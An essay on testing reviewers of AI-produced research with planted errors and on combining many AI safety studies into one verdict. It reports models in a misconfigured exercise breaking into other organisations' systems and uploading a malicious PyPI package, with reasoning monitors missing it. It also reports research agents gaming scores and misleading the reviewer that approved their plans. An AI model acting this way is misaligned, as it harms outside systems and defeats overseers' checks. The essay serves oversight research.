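The laboratory starts with agent-produced studies that have already passed a careful review. Someone who takes no part in the checking plants errors of the kinds agents make, such as a result typed into the code, a simpler method in place of the planned one, or failed runs left out of the report. That person changes the data, code, log and report wherever a real error of that kind would leave traces, and keeps a sealed list of the changes. The altered studies join the normal queue unannounced, along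 with unaltered ones used to measure how often the check raises false alarms. The person who planted the errors has to withdraw the altered studies before anyone outside receives them.

The laboratory should calculate a catch rate for each type of error. If reviewers find 24 of 30 planted unit errors, the catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Planting 30 errors of each of five types, with one error per study, would require 150 studies. Reviewing them at four hours each would take one person 15 weeks of full-time work.

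Laboratories that analyse blood or water take similar tests, known as proficiency testing. An outside organiser sends many laboratories the same sample and compares their results with its known contents. A laboratory can't avoid the kinds of sample it analyses poorly, because it doesn't choose what it is sent. If most laboratories get the same sample wrong, the fault probably lies in a shared method. But laboratories usually know which samples are tests and may take extra care with them. A planted study is easier to disguise because it can arrive as a folder of files like any other.

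### What human reviewers find

Medical editors ran planted-error tests on peer review long before language models existed. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to that number, which is another reason not to expect much from signing alone.

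Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers at the BMJ. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing. On average, reviewers found 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper and 3.0 (33%) in the third.

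The trial behind these figures, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-taught package. Both groups then found more major errors than untrained reviewers, but the advantage was gone six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open publishing in biology.

The chance of stopping a bad paper depends on how many errors it contains as well as on the catch rate per error. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each error, the chance of noticing at least one is 96% in a paper with nine errors (1 − 0.7^9) but 30% in a paper with one. Reviewers may also stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper, so a test with nine errors per paper could understate how many they can find. A laboratory should plant about as many errors per study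 as it expects to occur naturally, which will usually be one.

### Machine reviewers and planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and flipped signs to citations that reversed a cited paper's conclusion. Twelve AI reviewers received each astrophysics paper in four versions, one with no planted errors and three with up to four each. Eleven of them also received the machine-learning papers this way. The table gives some of the astrophysics catch rates. Skepthical is the researchers' own tool, which opens the cited papers and checks mathematics and numbers with software.

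| AI reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 8.9% | 42.2% | 19.0% | 44.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |

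Claude Code's catch rate more than doubled when it was given detailed instructions instead of a single sentence, with the same model and tools. It read the paper and replied in both cases, but with the detailed instructions it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the numbers. A catch rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

The totals also hide weaknesses on particular types of error. Claude Code with detailed instructions caught nine in ten numerical errors but only about a quarter of the citation errors. It could download the cited papers but never did, whereas Skepthical's software requires this step. The 61% total would badly mislead a laboratory whose agents mostly make citation errors.

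False alarms are harder to measure because a paper without planted errors can still have errors of its own. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of the flags were clearly false. Because this is a share of flags, it doesn't show how often Skepthical would flag a sound paper, and someone still has to read every flag. Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Among those raised by the stronger reviewers, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other AI models judged most of the flags, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical ones.

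Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made the test harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many of its other comments were wrong.

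Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed the preregistration details from one paper, along with the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. No system flagged either omission, although both could mean that the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the best. An agent that leaves out its failed runs makes the same kind of omission.

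These catch rates are much higher than the 25% to 33% in the medical trials, but the papers and errors were different, and few human referees would write 51 comments. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered papers and count the false alarms from both.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a paper written by an agent. The errors misrepresented the agent's code or logs. Four reviewers had only the paper and code, and found one planted error between them. Four others also had the research records and an AI model to search them, and found an average of 3.5 each. Eight people are too few for a reliable catch rate, and the researchers were testing their own system. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer with only the paper and code may catch almost nothing in an hour.

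### Errors that occurred naturally

Errors that real authors made are a harder test than planted ones, because people who had good reason to look for them missed them. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 such errors. Each error had led to a correction or a retraction, and the paper's authors had acknowledged it.

The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. The researchers counted every other flag as false. This could penalize a model for finding a genuine error missing from the benchmark, but experts who examined the flags on a few withdrawn papers found only one such error. Detection again depended on the type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, whereas GPT-4.1,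 a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

Developers have since replaced all ten models, so the 21.1% is out of date. The 71% that GPT-5.5 scored on Litvak's errors doesn't measure the progress since then, because planted errors may be easier to find. To measure it, somebody would have to run the newer models on SPOT, after making sure they had not seen its errors in training.

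Researchers have also begun using AI systems to check published papers that have no list of known errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals, and found a "non-negligible" number. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of work by agents, describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

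That doesn't mean two-fifths of the papers are wrong. The true share depends on the checker's catch rate and its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound papers it flags:

share with errors = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the physics agent had the same catch rate (78.3%) and false-alarm rate (30.0%) as Luo and colleagues' auditor with logs and code. If it flagged 40% of the papers it checked, about 21% of all the papers checked would have errors. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead, that share would be about 44%. A test with planted errors and sound papers can measure both rates.

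People can't always tell which flags are right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes an agent and a human audit that checked the same 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86%. A third check of the roughly 48 disagreements found errors on both sides. A laboratory that treated the human audit as the answer key would have counted some of the agent's correct findings as false alarms.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

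If two reviewers work separately, comparing their findings can show roughly how many natural errors both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later checks what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B has found half of A's errors, so B's catch rate is about 50%. If B found 30 errors at that rate, there should be about 60 in total:

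estimated total = A's errors × B's errors / errors both found = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unseen.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers cannot detect the same kind of error. Suppose the studies also contain 40 omissions that neither reviewer can notice. The three counts stay at 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100 and the reviewers have missed 50 errors. This could easily happen if the reviewers are two copies of one model.

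The formula can underestimate the number of errors even when reviewers are able to find every type, if some types are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors, of which each reviewer independently finds 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which each finds 20%. Each reviewer finds 50 errors, and 34 of these are found by both. The formula gives about 74 errors (50 × 50 / 34) instead of 100, because the shared errors are mostly obvious ones, which leads it to overestimate the share of all errors that each reviewer finds. Applying the formula to each type separately gives the correct totals of 50 obvious errors (40 × 40 / 32) and 50 subtle ones (10 × 10 / 2).

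Separate calculations can't help with a type of error that neither reviewer ever finds, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A related correction would multiply the number of errors found by ten if reviewers catch a tenth of that type. Litvak considered this correction and concluded that it fails for the same reason. Planted errors can at least show the laboratory what its estimate leaves out, such as omissions if both reviewers miss all 20 planted ones.

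False alarms raise the estimate instead. If A also reports 20 errors that aren't real and B reports 15 different ones, the formula gives 60 × 45 / 20, or 135, so someone has to confirm the findings before counting them. The estimate will also be too high if the reviewers have different specialities, because they will share few findings even when together they have found most of the errors.

### How the test can mislead

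People plant the errors they can think of, which are mostly errors that people make, so a high catch rate is weak evidence that a safeguard will catch unfamiliar ones. A model can plant the errors instead, as in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, but it still works from a list that somebody wrote. The laboratory can improve the list by adding every real error that its checks missed and that was found later.

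Reviewers may also recognise the test. A person may notice that one paragraph doesn't sound like the rest, and an AI reviewer may pick up fainter traces of editing. As a precaution, testers can make harmless edits to the studies without planted errors, such as rewording a correct sentence. If reviewers flag those sentences unusually often, they are reacting to the editing, and the catch rate overstates their ability to find errors. Once a test is published, later models may also train on the answers. Litvak released his planted errors anyway because he thought demonstrating the method was worth more than keeping them secret.

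Test results no longer apply once the reviewing model changes, and a laboratory may not know about the change. Litvak notes that developers update some models without changing the name customers use to call them. In his test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Retesting the reviewer takes little time once the altered studies exist, so the laboratory can do it before every update and at regular intervals in between.

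A new version of the research agent can also make an old catch rate wrong, even if the reviewers haven't changed. Suppose human reviewers catch 80% of unit errors and 10% of omissions. If 80% of the agent's errors involve units and the rest are omissions, the reviewers catch 66% of all errors. If the next version makes so few unit errors that they account for only 20% of the total, the same reviewers catch 24%. The laboratory can reuse the separate rates for unit errors and omissions as long as the new version's errors are no harder to spot, but it needs a new audit to learn how common each type has become.

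## Combining many AI-produced studies into one safety judgement

A laboratory can add a missed error to its next planted-error test only after somebody has found it. Most research allows time for that, because although a wrong paper may mislead other scientists for years, an experiment is likely to contradict it eventually. There may be much less time when AI agents study whether the next AI system is safe. If they wrongly conclude that it is, the developer may release the system before anyone notices the mistake.

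Developers expect to rely on agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems start improving themselves, because human researchers could not keep up.

### A judgement that Anthropic had to revise

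Anthropic has already revised one safety judgement after incidents in four cybersecurity exercises. Its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it, and they broke into other organisations' systems. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

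Anthropic's first report, in July, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. The July report and a monitor that raised no alarm would therefore not have been independent reassurances, since both relied on the assumption that a model's written reasoning shows what it believes.

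An AI-run search behind the July report had also missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four incidents. The correction came early enough for Anthropic to add new tests, but a similar correction might come too late for a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### From flawed judgement to a flawed verdict

Bowkis and colleagues address that case. They consider a plan in which one generation of agents works with people to study the next generation, which then helps to study the one after that. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, a single judgement, based on many studies, of how likely the new system is to be safe, meaning that it is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal document or one person's opinion. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't sabotaging it, and they set aside cases where researchers know they have failed,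 to focus on wrong assessments that everyone believes.

The argument starts from tasks that have no clear test of success. Some of these are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others, people make systematic errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Safety research has many such tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to have a flaw, and must judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

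Bowkis and colleagues next argue that these tasks produce errors inside single studies. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will repeat those flaws. Training and review will tend to leave behind the errors that reviewers miss, including some unlike any human mistake. If agents also begin to design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. Later, agents may offer arguments that people can't follow.

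Even when each study is sound and states its own uncertainty correctly, the combined verdict will be overconfident if the studies could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of how models behave. They conclude that the real risk would be much higher than the papers suggest, but they don't calculate it.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

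Suppose each of ten studies has a 0.9 probability of reporting "safe" if the system is safe and a 0.3 probability if it isn't. A "safe" report is then three times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the studies are independent, ten "safe" reports are 3^10, or about 59,000, times as likely from a safe system. A reader who initially thought both equally likely would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

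Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that every study reports "safe" if it is. The chance of ten "safe" reports is then:

- for a safe system, 0.9 × 0.9^10 + 0.1 = 0.414
- for an unsafe system, 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 = 0.100

Even though none of the ten studies has misreported anything, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1, and the same reader should put the chance that the system is unsafe at nearly 1 in 5.

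The table shows how the ratio changes with the evidence. Every study in it reports "safe", and any two assumptions in it are independent of each other.

| Evidence | Ratio in favour of "safe" |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 59,000 to 1 |
| Ten studies, one shared assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 4 to 1 |
| Twenty studies with that shared assumption | 2 to 1 |
| Ten studies, one shared assumption with a 1% chance of being false | 36 to 1 |
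| Two groups of five, each group with its own 10% assumption | 38 to 1 |
| Three groups of three, each group with its own 10% assumption | 225 to 1 |

When every study reports "safe", doubling their number from ten to 20 makes the evidence of safety weaker. About two of 20 sound studies should report "unsafe" even if the system is safe, so a unanimous result suggests that the assumption is false and the studies can't detect anything. Nine "safe" reports and one "unsafe" would favour "safe" by about 2,800 to 1, because the one "unsafe" report proves that the studies can produce that result. That figure depends on the extreme premise that no study can report "unsafe" if the assumption is false. If each study still had a 5% chance of doing so, the ratio would be only about 12 to 1.

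Varying the assumptions behind the studies helps far more than adding studies. Nine studies in three groups, each relying on a different assumption, provide over 50 times as much support as ten that share one assumption. A laboratory can get a similar benefit by testing the shared assumption, since reducing the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% increases the support ninefold.

### Proposed remedies

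The calculation above is a small belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain things affect which others and how strongly. Specialists in safety engineering have proposed such networks for mapping linked evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest they may help. To build one, an assessor has to write down the shared assumptions, which is useful in itself. But the network includes only the assumptions somebody has thought of, and the answer depends on probabilities nobody has measured. If the assessor lowers the estimated chance that the shared assumption is false from 10% to 0.1%, the ratio rises from 4 to about 350.

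Dependencies between studies can also be hard to detect. Suppose two coins are tossed, and consider three facts: how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A map that links studies only in pairs could therefore miss a dependence among three. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once. A cautious assessor can add an unknown shared flaw to the map. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would make every study wrongly find the system safe, no number of unanimous studies could raise the likelihood ratio in favour of safety above 20 to 1.

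Another remedy is to rely on fewer, more decisive studies. A single study that reports "safe" 99% of the time for a safe system and 1% of the time for an unsafe one gives a ratio of about 9 to 1, even if it depends on the 10% assumption. That is better than ten weaker studies, and people can also check a single study thoroughly. However, if an agent picks the key studies out of thousands, the assessor has to trust the agent's choice.

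Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. This would reduce the amount of reading, but it rewards fidelity to the original research rather than truth. If the originals share a false assumption, the new studies could repeat it and still score well.

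Agents could also train on problems with known answers, such as research completed after their training data ends. Testing them on sets of linked events would show whether they treat related evidence as independent. This is the easiest remedy to try, and it could expose agents that combine evidence badly, but it can't show that a good score carries over to the real question. An agent that has learned to predict the results of honesty tests may know only how models behave in those tests. Finding out whether it can also tell if a model is honest would require a reliable way to check its answers, which researchers lack.

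The remaining proposal is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two agents argue about a conclusion, and a human judges the one step that their disagreement depends on. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the real one. Combining the answers is also hard. Human judges could correctly rate each of the ten studies as 3 to 1 evidence and multiply the ratings to get 59,000 to 1, which would be justified only if the studies were independent. Bowkis and colleagues write that existing methods don't deal satisfactorily with linked probabilities. Splitting up the judgement therefore helps more with errors inside studies than with errors in combining them.

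### Automated researchers that reduced ten failures

Recent results on the research itself are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five public benchmarks, without seeing the test questions. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

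The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They appeared in nearly all comparisons on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, another sign that varied evidence matters.

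Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The conditions favoured the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

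They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents, the monitor that approved code and the reviewer that confirmed cheating all ran on Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some blind spots.

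The experiment answers doubts about whether agents can do useful safety research when a measure of success already exists. It doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' main argument, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does. They chose this task partly because fixed benchmarks, rather than human judgement, determine whether a fix works. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic's testing had a gap of this kind for the mixed signals Mythos 5 faced.

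Someone also has to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups choosing measures with theoretical research, which is harder to automate because progress is harder to verify. He adds that developers might become better at making systems safe than at measuring their safety.

That possibility gives the experiment some bearing on the final verdict. If better training raised the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 90% before any testing, ten studies that together favour "safe" by 4 to 1 would bring that chance to about 97%. But the training could also make the tests less informative. If an unsafe system trained against similar tests reported "safe" with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, even ten independent studies would favour "safe" by only about 58 to 1.

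The agents also used very similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on answers it had written itself, so their successes are not independent evidence.

### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the fullest case for going ahead with automation. He now works at Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. He expects that making very capable AI safe will take a great deal of work, possibly in little time, and he thinks developers have "a real shot" at automating that work safely. They would need to evaluate the research well, prevent or withstand scheming by the AIs, and invest enough time and money.

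His optimism depends on the kind of research. Some work is judged only by whether a number improved. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which experiments can contradict a theory, and he thinks people have a good record of judging it. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. He plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, agents could run large numbers of experiments on debate or on how to read a model's internal workings.

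He also lowers the target to agents that only match the best human experts, so people wouldn't have to judge superhuman research at this stage. Companies want AI for biology and other sciences where work is similarly hard to evaluate, so he expects many people to work on those evaluation problems.

Carlsmith's plan is a good reply to the claim that errors inside studies will be hard to prevent, since it describes how the remedies could improve, but it is weaker on how to combine the studies into one judgement. Carlsmith says that a case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because it involves "stitching together" different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He doubts that this requires major conceptual advances at the first stage. He also admits that splitting up a judgement may not go far, since a large team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new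 work in string theory, however small the pieces. His plan could still help with combination if the experiments tested how well agents and people weigh linked evidence on questions whose answers are known.

### Human researchers share assumptions too

Human scientists read the same papers and use the same methods, and they can all make the same mistake, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues list shared human biases among the causes of linked errors. They claim that agents will make the problem worse because copies of a model share their training and because more studies create more links to track. This is plausible because different language models often make the same mistakes, but nobody has measured whether agents' safety studies share more errors than human studies do.

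If human studies turned out to be just as closely linked, agents would be no worse than people in this respect, but the ten studies would provide only 4 to 1 evidence, whoever wrote them. Agents could also produce a hundred studies on one assumption before a critic had tested it, which matters when a release date is near.

An assessor who knows all this can avoid false confidence by trusting the studies less, but the research might then fail to settle the question. A developer that starts at even odds and wants the chance that its system is unsafe to be below 1% needs a likelihood ratio of more than 99 to 1 in favour of safety. Ten unanimous studies that share one assumption can provide that only if the assumption has at most about a 0.35% chance of being false.
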